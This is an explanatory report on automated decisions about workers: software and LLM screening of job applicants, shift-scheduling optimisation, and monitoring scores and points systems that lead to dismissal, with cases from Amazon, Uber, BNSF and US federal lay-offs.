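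To measure the effect, Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of applicants whom every position rejected with the share they would expect if the decisions were independent. For independent decisions, the chance of total rejection is the product of the positions' rejection rates:

P(rejected by all) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If every position independently rejected half of its applicants, which is more than the average in the data, about 6% of people who applied to four positions (1 in 16) would be rejected by all of them, as would about 0.1% of people who applied to ten (1 in 1,024). The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The researchers also calculated the expected share using each position's real rejection rate, and the actual share was higher for every number of applications.

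They then took a random sample of applicants and ran their game results through models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. This was possible because the same game results always produce the same score. Each of the 939 people with usable results would have been recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models.

That is little help to someone who can't apply for 495 jobs in different cities and professions. The researchers therefore limited the simulation to models that each person might realistically have faced, meaning those that had screened other applicants to the same jobs. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Passing this screening only means that a recruiter may read the application.

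It is uncertain how much of this is due to monoculture. Some applicants may be less suited to the work they want, in which case ten recruiters deciding independently would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

They offer a comparison with an earlier study, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. Total rejection in that study was about as common as independent decisions would predict. But the study probably understates how often employers without shared software would all reject the same real applicant. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing apart from characteristics such as race, sex and age, so few of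 them would have been weak candidates everywhere. Real applicants differ much more, so some correlation between employers' decisions would be normal even without shared software.

The data also end in December 2022, and the software scored applicants on games rather than CVs. Employers who rank CVs with the same LLM could all reject the same applicant more often than pymetrics's clients did, because pymetrics trained its models on different companies' staff. They could also do so less often, since applicants can rewrite a CV between applications but can't replay the games. No comparable study of LLM screening exists to show which is more likely.

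Concentration among vendors extends to government. As of May 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies and over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from HireVue, another hiring vendor, according to a trade article that Bommasani and colleagues cite. The figure doesn't show which posts the agencies fill this way or whether a low score ends an application, but it does mean that one company's error could affect recruitment at most of the largest federal agencies at once. The researchers point out that an outage at HireVue could also delay hiring across thousands of employers.

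### Automated interviews

In some automated interviews, the applicant records answers to fixed questions. In newer ones, an AI system talks with the applicant, asks follow-up questions and produces a transcript. Two field experiments tested these conversational interviews on real vacancies, and the software had much more control in one than in the other.

In the larger study, a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants had already passed an initial screening. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in *Voice AI in Firms* that those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, which means 112 offers for every 100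 made to the same number of applicants interviewed by humans. They were also more likely to start work and stay in the job, and those hired were no less productive.

Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made every hiring decision in both groups, so the AI agent only informed those decisions. But because the firm assigned applicants at random, the extra offers must be due to the agent, and some people got jobs that they would not have got after being interviewed by a person.

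Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the AI interviews were more structured and consistent from one applicant to the next, while still responding to individual answers. Jabarian and Henkel associate this with more information relevant to hiring. A human interviewer who is tired or rushed may forget to ask about something that would have helped the applicant. However, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews, and technical glitches disrupted roughly 7% of them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

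The other experiment gave software far more control, although a person still made the final decision. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied 36,862 applicants for a junior software developer post advertised by micro1, which makes an AI interviewer and employs two of the researchers. They randomly assigned 70% of applicants to an AI interview and 30% to a conventional process based on CVs.

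About 23,000 people were invited to the AI interview, and 5,560 completed it. An LLM rated their skills, their manner and the likelihood that they were not cheating. To pass, an applicant needed at least a mid-level rating in three programming skills and in soft skills, a high enough score for honesty, and two years' experience. Only 286 people passed. Recruiters then removed those they judged to be cheating and chose 35 for a final interview with a person.

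Micro1 says recruiters using its product inspect each report, video and transcript before deciding whom to advance, which would mean the software recommends rather than decides. In the experiment, however, recruiters chose from the 286 people who met the pass mark, after it had eliminated 95% of those who completed the interview. People set the pass mark, but an LLM produced most of the ratings it was applied to, so the software effectively decided the outcome for more than 5,000 applicants.

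Many more people dropped out without being rejected. Three quarters of those invited never completed the AI interview, perhaps because they disliked the idea or had other things to do. Aka and colleagues found little evidence that those who dropped out were better or worse qualified, though they were slightly older and more experienced.

The conventional process also used software. An algorithm scored every CV from 0 to 100, and recruiters could see the scores when they picked their own 35 finalists. Because 1,400 applicants had the maximum score, these recruiters had far more people to choose from than those in the other group.

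The final interviewers, who did not know which process each finalist had come through, passed 54% of the finalists from the AI interviews and 34% of those from the conventional process. With 35 finalists in each group, the difference is about seven people. The standard error is 12 percentage points, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 40 points. The result is encouraging for AI interviews, but it is much less certain than one would expect from the number of applicants.

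### What the recruiter can still decide

None of these studies describes software making a job offer by itself. At the end of the process, it supplies scores, transcripts and a suggested ranking, and a recruiter or manager chooses. However much the scores sway her, the recruiter can reject anyone the software passed but can't hire an applicant whose file she never opens.

How many applications go unread by a person depends largely on how many arrive. The evidence of heavy automated screening comes from jobs with thousands of applicants, where a recruiter without software might skim the first few hundred CVs and ignore the rest. A vacancy for an experienced, licensed grid operator might attract thirty applications, which one person can read in an afternoon. Software therefore probably has less control over who gets senior critical posts than over who gets the jobs in these experiments, unless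 the company applies the same filters to every vacancy.

Trainee posts, by contrast, require no licence, attract many more applicants and are much better suited to automated screening. In ten years, a grid company that promotes from within will choose its senior operators from the trainees who passed software screening this year.

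## How does software decide who works which shift?

Scheduling software typically assigns shifts in four steps. It forecasts how much work there will be, turns the forecast into shifts to fill, lists who is qualified and rested enough for each shift, and chooses the cheapest lawful combination of people.

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how retail chains forecast the labour they need. To plan week 20, a chain's finance department starts with the same store's sales or customer numbers from week 20 of the previous year. One proprietary algorithm adjusts the figure for business trends and the weather, and another converts expected sales into hours of labour. Full-time staff receive their hours first, and part-timers share the rest according to their availability. If the forecast is 50 hours too low, part-timers lose most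 or all of those hours without anyone having judged their work.

Who gets a shift can also depend heavily on who the software treats as eligible. Teambridge sells scheduling software to staffing agencies and healthcare operators, among others. According to its *How AI Is Rewiring Hourly Workforce Management in 2026*, the software blocks any assignment that would give someone two shifts less than eight hours apart or put a worker without a valid food-handler card in a kitchen. The person in charge can adjust the roster before publishing it. By the vendor's account, then, the software recommends a roster (degree 2 on the four-step scale) but decides alone who is ineligible for it (degree 4), using rules that people wrote.

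### The cheapest lawful roster

The last step is a problem in optimisation. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if worker i gets shift j and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢⱼ be the cost of giving that shift to that worker. The program looks for the roster that will

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

within these limits:

- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every shift j, so that exactly one person covers it.
- xᵢⱼ = 0 wherever worker i is not qualified for shift j.
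- xᵢⱼ + xᵢₖ ≤ 1 wherever shifts j and k are too close together for one person to rest in between.

The "cost" can include wages and penalty points for anything the employer wants to avoid, such as overtime, a long journey or a shift the worker dislikes.

Suppose three qualified workers are available for two shifts, and nobody may do both.

| | Monday night | Tuesday day |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
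| Ben | 2 | 3 |
| Cal | 4 | 4 |

Ana has the lowest cost for each shift, so without the rest rule she would work both, for a total cost of 2. With the rule, there are six possible rosters. The last column shows what happens if somebody raises the cost of Ben's Monday night from 2 to 4.

| Monday night | Tuesday day | Total cost | Total if Ben's Monday costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | **3** | 5 |
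| Ana | Ben | 4 | **4** |
| Ana | Cal | 5 | 5 |
| Cal | Ana | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | Cal | 6 | 8 |
| Cal | Ben | 7 | 7 |

At first Ben works on Monday and Ana on Tuesday. After the change they swap. Ana now works a night instead of a day because Ben's Monday cost went up, even though none of her own numbers changed. They swap once that cost rises above 3. At exactly 3 the two rosters tie, and the result may depend on a detail such as the order of names in the staff file.

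Cal gets no work in either case. Under the original figures, he would need a cost below 2 on one of the shifts to displace anyone, and he may not know that such a number exists.

Whoever sets the weights therefore decides who works which shift, perhaps without realising it. A head office that adds a penalty for long journeys may mean to help Ben, who lives an hour away, and never notice that it has put Ana on nights. The effect is much harder to see in a real workplace. Twenty workers and 21 shifts (three a day for a week) allow about 2 × 10²⁷ combinations before any rest rules apply, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one.

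*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) notes that coordinators have to change optimal schedules by hand when someone calls in sick or a task overruns, and that they may not know how a change affects the rest of the schedule. Suppose, with the original costs, that Ben suddenly can't work on Monday night but could work on Tuesday. A supervisor would probably call in Cal and leave Ana's shift unchanged, for a total of 5. The program would move Ana to Monday and Ben to Tuesday, for a total of 4, because its formula doesn't count the disruption to Ana's week. An employer who wants to avoid that disruption has to add a penalty for changing shifts after the schedule is published.

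### How weights and forecasts change people's hours

Around 2008, Ann Taylor, an American clothing chain, built individual sales figures into its scheduling. The system gave the busiest and most desirable hours to the employees who sold the most, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *On the Clock*. One employee who had usually worked 34 hours a week got only eight in some weeks.

Stephen Hoch, a marketing professor, pointed out that people with so few hours will look for another job, and that executives may have wanted this. The weights can also reinforce themselves, because a saleswoman who works quiet hours meets fewer customers. Unless the program allows for that, her sales figures fall and it assigns her even fewer busy hours.

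Gap, another clothing chain, let researchers run an experiment on its schedules. Its software filled each store's weekly budget of hours with whoever was available. Store managers could then change who worked each shift, and many did, because the program didn't account for skill. They had less freedom to change the total hours, since a manager who went over budget could expect an email to the whole district with her store highlighted in red. So the software only recommended who should work (degree 2), while the forecast and the budget largely determined how many hours there were to assign.

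Williams and colleagues compared 19 stores that tried to make schedules more stable with nine that did not, from November 2015 to August 2016. All 28 used the same software, so the experiment did not measure the effect of scheduling by computer. Managers in the 19 stores aimed for regular shift times and, where they could, gave people the same shifts each week, which usually meant overriding at least part of the computer's schedule. They also promised a core group of 77 part-timers at least 20 hours in most weeks, and the group's average rose from 21 hours a week to 26. These employees tended to be older and longer-serving than other part-timers, whose hours did not seem to fall as a result. Average hours across all employees did not rise.

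The business also gained. The researchers first estimated that median sales rose by 7%. A later analysis in *Management Science*, summarised in Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, found that sales rose by 3.3% and productivity by 5.1%. The stores made several changes at once, and 13 of them also received extra staff hours, so nobody can say how much any one change contributed. But the "cheapest" roster does not seem to have been the cheapest, because the formula included wages but not what an unstable schedule costs in lost experience and poor service.

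At Gap, changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the weekly variation in payroll hours. Managers attributed much of the rest to headquarters, which moved promotions, misjudged deliveries and announced visits by executives at short notice. One manager, given four days' warning of a visit, had to add 100 to 150 hours.

A more recent case involves LanguageLine, an American company whose interpreters work by phone and video for hospitals and courts. In 2025 it began using scheduling software from the vendor NiCE. *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes what happened to its interpreters afterwards. Yves Valerus, who interprets between Haitian Creole and English, had worked a regular full-time week. She began to find unpaid time off in her schedule, sometimes a day ahead and sometimes when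 she came back from lunch. Her income from the company fell by 18% in a year, and one part-timer's pay fell by more than 70%.

LanguageLine attributes the cuts to lower demand, which could explain the lost hours even if software played no part. Lower demand is a less convincing explanation for how the remaining hours are scheduled. Workers told Huo that the company had cut hours before, but that their schedules became more fragmented in 2025. Karolina Yermak, a Russian interpreter, described having seven hours off and then working for an hour and a half in the evening. A program that matches staff closely to expected calls will produce split shifts like this unless someone adds a penalty for them.

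LanguageLine confirms that it used the software to forecast calls and "determine schedules", which suggests degree 3 or 4. The degree depends on whether a manager could stop a cancellation before it reached the interpreter, which the company's statement does not cover. LanguageLine also says it is adjusting the system to give staff more stability. If it can, the earlier instability was at least partly due to the system's settings. Carlos Aramayo, a union leader, made the same point to the US Senate about software that sent hotel cleaners back and forth between floors, saying the results "are management decisions".

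The Shift Project's *How Well is Fair Workweek Working* counts ten American cities and states, including San Francisco, that have passed laws since 2015 to make schedules more predictable. Most of these laws cover only retail workers.

### What a manager knows and the program doesn't

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency comes closer than any of these examples to showing whether software assigns work better or worse than the manager it replaces. The agency's analysts prepare legal cases against companies, each with a strict deadline, and team leaders used to decide who got which case. In 2023 the agency gave 56 analysts lists of cases drawn up by an optimisation program, while team leaders went on choosing cases for another 39. The program had information on each case's complexity and deadline and on how much each analyst could handle. It spread the work more evenly than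 the team leaders had.

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that analysts who got their cases from the program finished fewer of them on time. Their on-time rate was about 5 percentage points below the 40% rate for analysts whose team leaders chose their cases. Fines and appeals were about the same in both groups, so the slower analysts did not do visibly better work.

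The likely reason is that team leaders gave complex cases to experienced analysts. They also knew from daily contact who wrote well and who coped with pressure, none of which was in the agency's data. The program was at a particular disadvantage with new recruits because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts.

The evidence is only suggestive. A difference of 5 points or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and without adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Team leaders also had fewer analysts to think about than usual, which may have made them better at matching people to cases.

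Here the software decided unless a person overruled it (degree 3). Team leaders had no say over the program's lists, though the agency later moved about 6% of cases to different analysts. The experiment also tested a much weaker use of the program, displaying a suggested completion date beside a case (degree 1). This raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly for cases that team leaders had assigned, though that estimate is nearly as uncertain. The researchers did not test a version in which the program proposed a list that the team leader could change.

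In an experiment at a Chinese warehouse, workers were 15.6% to 17.9% more productive when they believed that an algorithm had assigned their work, and they considered the assignments fairer, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The gain came from what workers believed about the source of their tasks, so it isn't evidence that the algorithm was better at matching people to work, which is what Ferreira and Cermeño León tested. The experiment does suggest that staff may welcome a program partly because it has no favourites. A manager who matches hard cases to her best people can look as if she has favourites.

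### Lists in a fixed order

A simpler program offers each shift to people in a fixed order, such as seniority, and gives it to the first who accepts. Suppose Ana is the most senior of the three workers, followed by Ben. If she prefers days, she turns down Monday night, Ben takes it, and she gets Tuesday. If she wants the extra pay for nights, she takes Monday and Ben can have Tuesday. Raising Ben's cost from 2 to 4 makes no difference because the program doesn't use costs, so the employer may pay 4 for a roster when one costing 3 was available.

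Such a list can run without a manager, which puts it at degree 4, even though the people who agreed on the order made the real choice.

Nineteen Gap stores had a shift-swapping app alongside their main scheduling system. Employees used it to give up shifts they didn't want, and colleagues could claim them without a manager's involvement. About a quarter of completed swaps took less than five minutes, so giving each shift to the first person who claims it favours people who can look at their phones at any moment. The app was also a poor way to cover emergencies. Colleagues picked up 72% of shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than 24 hours before they began.

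### Ranking workers on platforms

Online platforms receive jobs one at a time instead of filling a roster, so they have to decide who is offered each job. Suppose a platform offers every job to the highest-ranked worker nearby and goes down the list only when somebody declines. If everyone accepts four offers out of five, the second worker is offered one job in five, the third one in 25 and the fourth one in 125. At busy times the people at the top are already working, so more jobs reach the fourth. In a quiet month she may earn almost nothing, even though nobody has dismissed her. The software decides who gets each offer without any human involvement (degree 4).

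*More Than a Match* (Chen and Sun, 2025) studies a large Chinese delivery platform that works differently. It announces each job to nearby drivers and lets them apply. If several apply, an algorithm picks one. The customer then sees that driver's record and can cancel without penalty.

The platform keeps its rule for choosing drivers secret, so Chen and Sun trained a model on two weeks of its past choices in one city. The algorithm evidently favours drivers with high ratings, long service and good scores from the platform. Drivers in the top half of this ranking earned about 15% more per hour than those in the bottom half who were working at the same time. Some of that gap may reflect which jobs they applied for. The ranking has limited influence because half of the jobs attracted no more than two applicants, and a driver who applies alone gets the job automatically.

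Customers accepted the software's choice of driver 91% of the time. Since they can refuse, the software decides unless a person overrules it (degree 3). But customers see only the chosen driver, so nobody reviews the applicants the software rejected.

In Chen and Sun's simulations, choosing among applicants at random would reduce the platform's commission by 3.5% and leave low-ranked drivers about 2% better off. Favouring the top drivers much more strongly would also reduce revenue, because too many of the others would stop working. If the model is right, a platform has a commercial reason to leave enough work for its low-ranked workers, at least while it still needs them at busy times. The results are preliminary, and the average losses they show are far too small to deprive anyone of a livelihood.

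On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Taskrabbit, clients search for workers and choose whom to hire, but the platform sets the order of the results. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Alex Wood and colleagues in which ratings and rankings steered work away from lower-rated freelancers. This threatened some of those freelancers' livelihoods even though they remained on the platform.

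As with ranked CVs, the software recommends the freelancers near the top of the list (degree 2). Unless the client keeps scrolling, it in effect rejects those further down (degree 3).

A freelancer also has difficulty showing that this has happened to her. As Wang points out, an empty calendar could mean that demand has fallen, clients want something else, a change to her profile has made her harder to find, or the platform has ranked her lower. An employee who disappears from a roster can ask her manager why, but a freelancer would need the platform's records of which jobs were available on the days she got none and how the algorithm chose among the people who could have done them.

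## When does a monitoring score cost someone a job?

A low ranking can leave a freelancer without work even though nobody has dismissed her. A low score can also end a job outright, usually in five steps. The employer records what a worker does, software turns the record into a metric and compares it with a threshold, a worker who falls short gets a warning, and enough warnings lead to dismissal. A person can intervene at any step, but the later she does, the less she can see of what happened.

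### Three automatic warnings

Suppose Mira packs boxes in a warehouse. Her scanner records every item she handles and every hour she is logged in. Each Sunday a program calculates her items per hour and emails her a warning if the rate is below 90. A third warning within 12 months triggers a termination notice.

| Week | Items | Hours | Items per hour | What the scanner did not record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
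| 1 | 3,400 | 40 | 85 | The conveyor stopped for three hours |
| 4 | 3,520 | 40 | 88 | Nothing; Mira was slow |
| 7 | 3,480 | 40 | 87 | Mira spent two hours training a colleague |

The program's arithmetic is right every time. But if someone had subtracted the stoppage and the training from Mira's hours, her rate would have been 92 in both of those weeks, and she would have received one warning instead of three.

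Mira's shift supervisor saw the conveyor stop and could have corrected her hours the same day. He could also have cancelled the warning on Monday, if the program allowed it and he remembered the stoppage. The personnel manager who receives the termination notice in week 8 works in another building. The file she has contains three scores below 90 and no arithmetic errors, and she would have to talk to Mira or the supervisor to learn anything else.

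The software's degree of control over the dismissal depends on what happens to that notice. If it is a draft until the personnel manager approves it, the software recommends (degree 2). If it takes effect on Friday unless the manager withdraws it, the software decides unless a person overrules it (degree 3). If Mira's badge stops working on Sunday night, the software decides alone (degree 4).

Small errors add up under a rule like this. Suppose another worker always meets the target, but one weekly score in 50 wrongly comes out too low, at random. Her chance of three or more false warnings in 52 weeks is:

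1 − 0.98⁵² − (52 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵¹) − (1,326 × 0.02² × 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 8.6%

If her supervisor catches half of the false warnings, the chance falls to 1.5%. Catching half of the errors early therefore prevents more than four fifths of the unjust termination notices. Real errors are unlikely to be random, though. A worker with a faulty scanner might get a false warning every week, while her colleagues never get one.

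### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon used a system much like Mira's. In 2018 a worker dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse for missing targets complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, claiming that the real reason was legally protected activity. Amazon's lawyer replied that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without supervisors' input (Lecher, 2019, *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, The Verge). The threshold for dismissal, according to the lawyer as quoted in the NZ Herald, was two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, within 12 months.

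The warehouse fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, according to CBS News. That was roughly a tenth of the staff.

After the letter became public, Amazon denied that an automatic system dismisses anyone and said that supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that managers could stop a warning if the worker's answer satisfied them, but that by the lawyer's account the termination after several warnings was automatic. In Mira's case, this would mean the shift supervisor had a say but the personnel manager did not.

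The lawyer's letter and the denial can both be true, because a system can generate every notice by itself and still let a supervisor cancel it. That would be degree 3. Amazon also had reason to stress different parts of the process to different audiences. Showing that supervisors had no input helped its case before the NLRB, since a supervisor who plays no part in a dismissal can't use it to punish an activist. With the press, it helped to show that people were in charge.

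The NLRB seems never to have tested the lawyer's description. The worker withdrew the complaint. *Amazon, Inc* (2018), an NLRB docket entry that fits the case, shows a Baltimore charge that ended on 13 September 2018, nine days after the date of the letter. The best evidence of who decided would be how many notices supervisors cancelled, and why.

In June 2021, Amazon said it would start averaging "time off task", the minutes when a worker's scanner sits idle, over a longer period, according to the blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026). For example, one idle hour averaged over a five-day week comes to 12 minutes a day. A change like that could spare many workers a warning without giving supervisors any more say.

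*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) gives a more recent account, based on a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers that followed their online communities and interviewed 16 of them. Amazon tracks labour through devices and through barcodes on products and workers' badges. The work it records can differ from the work people did, and someone then has to resolve the difference. Workers also had what they called "tricks" for dealing with the system. If some tricks raise a worker's score, a low score may partly mean that she hasn't learned them yet.

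Cheon and Erickson cite earlier warehouse research in which managers based sanctions and dismissals on such scores. So people take part in both correcting the records and acting on the scores. Sixteen interviews can't show how many errors go uncorrected, or how many of those managers would have kept a worker whose score was too low.

### Uber and Ola

A platform driver usually has no supervisor who saw what happened. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal. The other two concerned drivers' access to the data the companies held about them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers’ rights*.

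Uber had accused the four drivers of fraud. It told the court that software only raised the suspicion, and that one or more members of its Risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. Uber did not persuade the court that this review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no example of the Risk team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

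A lower court had accepted Uber's argument about human review. The appeal court overturned that finding and held that the decisions were solely automated, according to Turner (2023), a barrister. (WageIndicator's summary ends with the opposite conclusion, that people were meaningfully involved, which conflicts with its own account of the reasoning and with every other report of the case.)

Uber had to show that its reviewers made a real difference, and it failed. By Uber's account, the software was at degree 2, because it flagged a driver and a person decided. The court in effect put it at degree 4, without having to find that nobody worked in the Kraków office. Somebody may have opened each file and clicked a button, as the Dutch student-grant officers did in the 1980s.

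The Ola case is weaker evidence about dismissal because it was about data. Across the three cases, the judges counted several kinds of decision as automated, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating the probability that a driver is committing fraud, and closing accounts on suspicion of fraud. A fraud score does not necessarily end a driver's job, but it was the metric used in the process that led to the Uber drivers losing theirs.

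The drivers did not win their accounts back, but the court ordered Uber to explain which factors had counted and how heavily, so that they could challenge the closures. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, with penalties of €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by the drivers' union, ADCU. In a separate case in April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate other drivers whom the company had dismissed without further explanation or a right of appeal, the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports.

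These cases involve too few drivers to show how often platforms close accounts automatically or how often appeals succeed. Even a reliable success rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 100 drivers appeal and 40 win. The success rate is 40%, but the platform has reversed only 4% of its closures. If reviewers judged every appeal correctly, the share of wrongful closures could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, depending on how many of the 900 drivers who didn't appeal had a good case. If reviewers mostly repeat the software's conclusions, a low success rate is weak evidence that the closures were right.

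More useful evidence would describe what the reviewers can do. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in March 2026, recommends requiring platforms to keep a public register of their algorithms. Each entry would specify whether the algorithm makes decisions or only recommends them, how much authority its human overseers have and what training they have received. With such a register, the drivers would have known before going to court whether the Kraków team had the power to reject a fraud signal.

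### Attendance points on a railway

BNSF Railway, one of the largest freight railways in the United States, carries petroleum and chemicals, so driving its trains is critical work. On 1 February 2022 it introduced an attendance policy called Hi-Viz, which gives each crew member a balance of points and deducts points for absences.

Crew members started with 30 points. Most of them were on call nearly all the time and had 90 minutes or two hours to report for work. They lost between 2 and 25 points for being unavailable, with the largest deductions on days such as holidays and Super Bowl Sunday, according to Michigan Public (2022). They earned back 4 points for 14 days of continuous availability. A worker whose balance reached zero faced a 10-day suspension and restarted with 15 points. The penalty was a 20-day suspension the second time and dismissal the third.

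BNSF's management set these numbers itself while it was still negotiating with the unions over attendance, and the unions threatened to strike. In *BNSF Railway Company v. International Association of Sheet Metal Air Rail* (2022), Judge Mark Pittman of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas called the policy "harsh" but barred a strike, because an arbitrator had to decide whether the existing labour agreements allowed the policy. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen told its members that the unions had then chosen arbitration before a board with the power to overturn it. The Hi-Viz policy was still in force three years later.

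BNSF described Hi-Viz as a "time management dashboard", according to Vantuono (2022), in *BNSF “Hi-Viz” Attendance Policy Rankling Rank-and-File*. Hi-Viz keeps the score on which dismissals depend, so it has more control than the degree 1 that "dashboard" suggests. Deductions depend on the type of absence and the date, under a rule written entirely by people. A person seems to step in only at the end. In a letter published by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a Colorado railroader wrote that reaching zero brings a "letter of investigation".

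Such an investigation protects a worker only if it can consider more than the balance, which the dashboard already shows. For example, an investigator who asks why an engineer was absent might spare someone who was in hospital. A worker can take a dismissal to arbitration, but in a sworn statement filed by the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (2022), the union's president, Dennis Pierce, said this can take years, without pay or health insurance in the meantime.

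BNSF has agreed to stronger review in certain other cases, apparently those connected with reports of injuries. Under the US Department of Labor's *Accord Regarding BNSF Policies*, a senior manager and a company lawyer must help review these cases before BNSF disciplines an employee.

Pierce also warned about safety. An engineer who expects a call at eight in the morning may plan his rest around it and then get the call at midnight. If he took unpaid time off because he was tired, he lost points. BNSF's own rules support Pierce's account, listing fatigue with sickness and family emergencies among the absences that cost points. The policy was intended to put more crews on trains, but it could also lead more people to work while tired.

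BNSF replied that federal law prevents crews from working more than six days in a row, and that crews averaged about 24 hours off between shifts, a figure that had risen under Hi-Viz. That average doesn't help an engineer who is called in eight hours early. But BNSF reported its lowest ever rate of employee injuries in 2025 and 13% fewer equipment incidents than the year before. Many things besides fatigue affect those figures, so they can't show that the policy is harmless.

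BNSF has changed the points several times. In June 2022, according to Luczak's *BNSF Modifying 'Hi-Viz' Attendance Policy*, it dropped an extra penalty for absences just before a holiday and let the people who worked the most hours bank up to 37 points. In August 2023, BNSF and the engineers' union reached a tentative agreement on up to eight days of paid sick leave without penalty.

The rules later became stricter. The details come from *We are just numbers around here* (2025), a report by the World Socialist Web Site, which campaigns for socialism. The report relies heavily on workers' accounts and is hostile to both the company and the union leadership.

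| | Early 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest deduction for a day off | 2 points | 10 points |
| Availability needed to earn points | 14 days for 4 points | 25 days for 5 points |
| Maximum balance | 37 points | 30 points |
| Days off, at the smallest deduction, that use up 30 points | 15 | 3 |
| Availability needed to recover from one such day | 14 days | 50 days |

The last two rows follow from the others if the worker earns no points between absences. In both years the software subtracted points and displayed a balance. Because someone at headquarters changed a few numbers, an engineer who took three ordinary days off could now face discipline.

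BNSF's scheduling software may also make it harder to avoid losing points. Crews must take most of their annual leave in Monday-to-Sunday blocks. An engineer's wife told the World Socialist Web Site (*A severely catastrophic situation*, 2026) that the system does not accept requests for certain Mondays in the 2027 calendar, roughly one in five, which rules out about ten whole weeks. The site has seen evidence from the scheduling system, though the account comes from one family. If it is right, the software blocks those requests on its own (degree 4), under a rule that a person entered. An engineer might have to use points to attend a wedding in one of those weeks.

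A points system can also lead people to quit. Pierce said in May 2022 that Hi-Viz had caused hundreds of employees to quit. BNSF said it had more train crew than a year earlier. Both claims could be true if BNSF hired people faster than they left, in which case it would have enough people but fewer experienced ones.

### Software that selects people for lay-offs

In a lay-off, the employer first decides how many posts to cut and then chooses who will go. Software can help with that choice even if no one has monitored the workers or found fault with them. The best-known example is AutoRIF, a decades-old program from the US Department of Defense. Its name comes from "reduction in force", the US government's term for a mass lay-off.

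In early 2025, while the Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce, WIRED reported that engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, were modifying AutoRIF. In *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Kunkler (2025) raised the possibility of an algorithm firing federal workers. But she noted that AutoRIF was meant to help people decide whom to let go, and that it was unclear what the engineers were changing.

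A former government personnel official told WIRED that the existing rules required staff to confirm all the data by hand, even when they used an automated system, and allowed employees to examine the lists, according to Raw Story. If agencies followed those rules, AutoRIF was at degree 2. But an official could check the data without reconsidering the choice, for example by correcting an employee's start date and then accepting whatever ranking the program produced.

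By May 2025 the new version was ready for demonstrations and testing. Four anonymous sources told Reuters that developers at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, had turned AutoRIF into a web-based program. Three of the sources said it had been renamed the "Workforce Reshaping Tool". DZRH's *DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts* relays that the program could identify people to lay off much faster than the manual process agencies were then using. The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts* adds that agencies had barely used the old program in recent years.

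These reports show that the software existed and that OPM planned to offer it to agencies, but not that it selected anyone who lost a job. Reuters' sources described the process at the time as manual, which suggests that people had drawn up the lists for the cuts made up to then. OPM's *Reductions in Force* page lists "Automated RIF software" among the subjects on which its experts advise agencies, but that is not evidence that an agency has used it.

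Producing dismissal lists faster could let more errors through, even if people still approve every list. An office that spends weeks compiling a list by hand will come across some of the wrong dates and missing records. If a program produces the list in an afternoon, someone has to go looking for those errors, probably under pressure from whoever wanted the list quickly. For critical work, the list also needs to account for what the remaining staff can do. A program that ranks employees one at a time could select the only two people who know how to restart a system, unless someone has set it to keep one of them.

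### How often nobody decides

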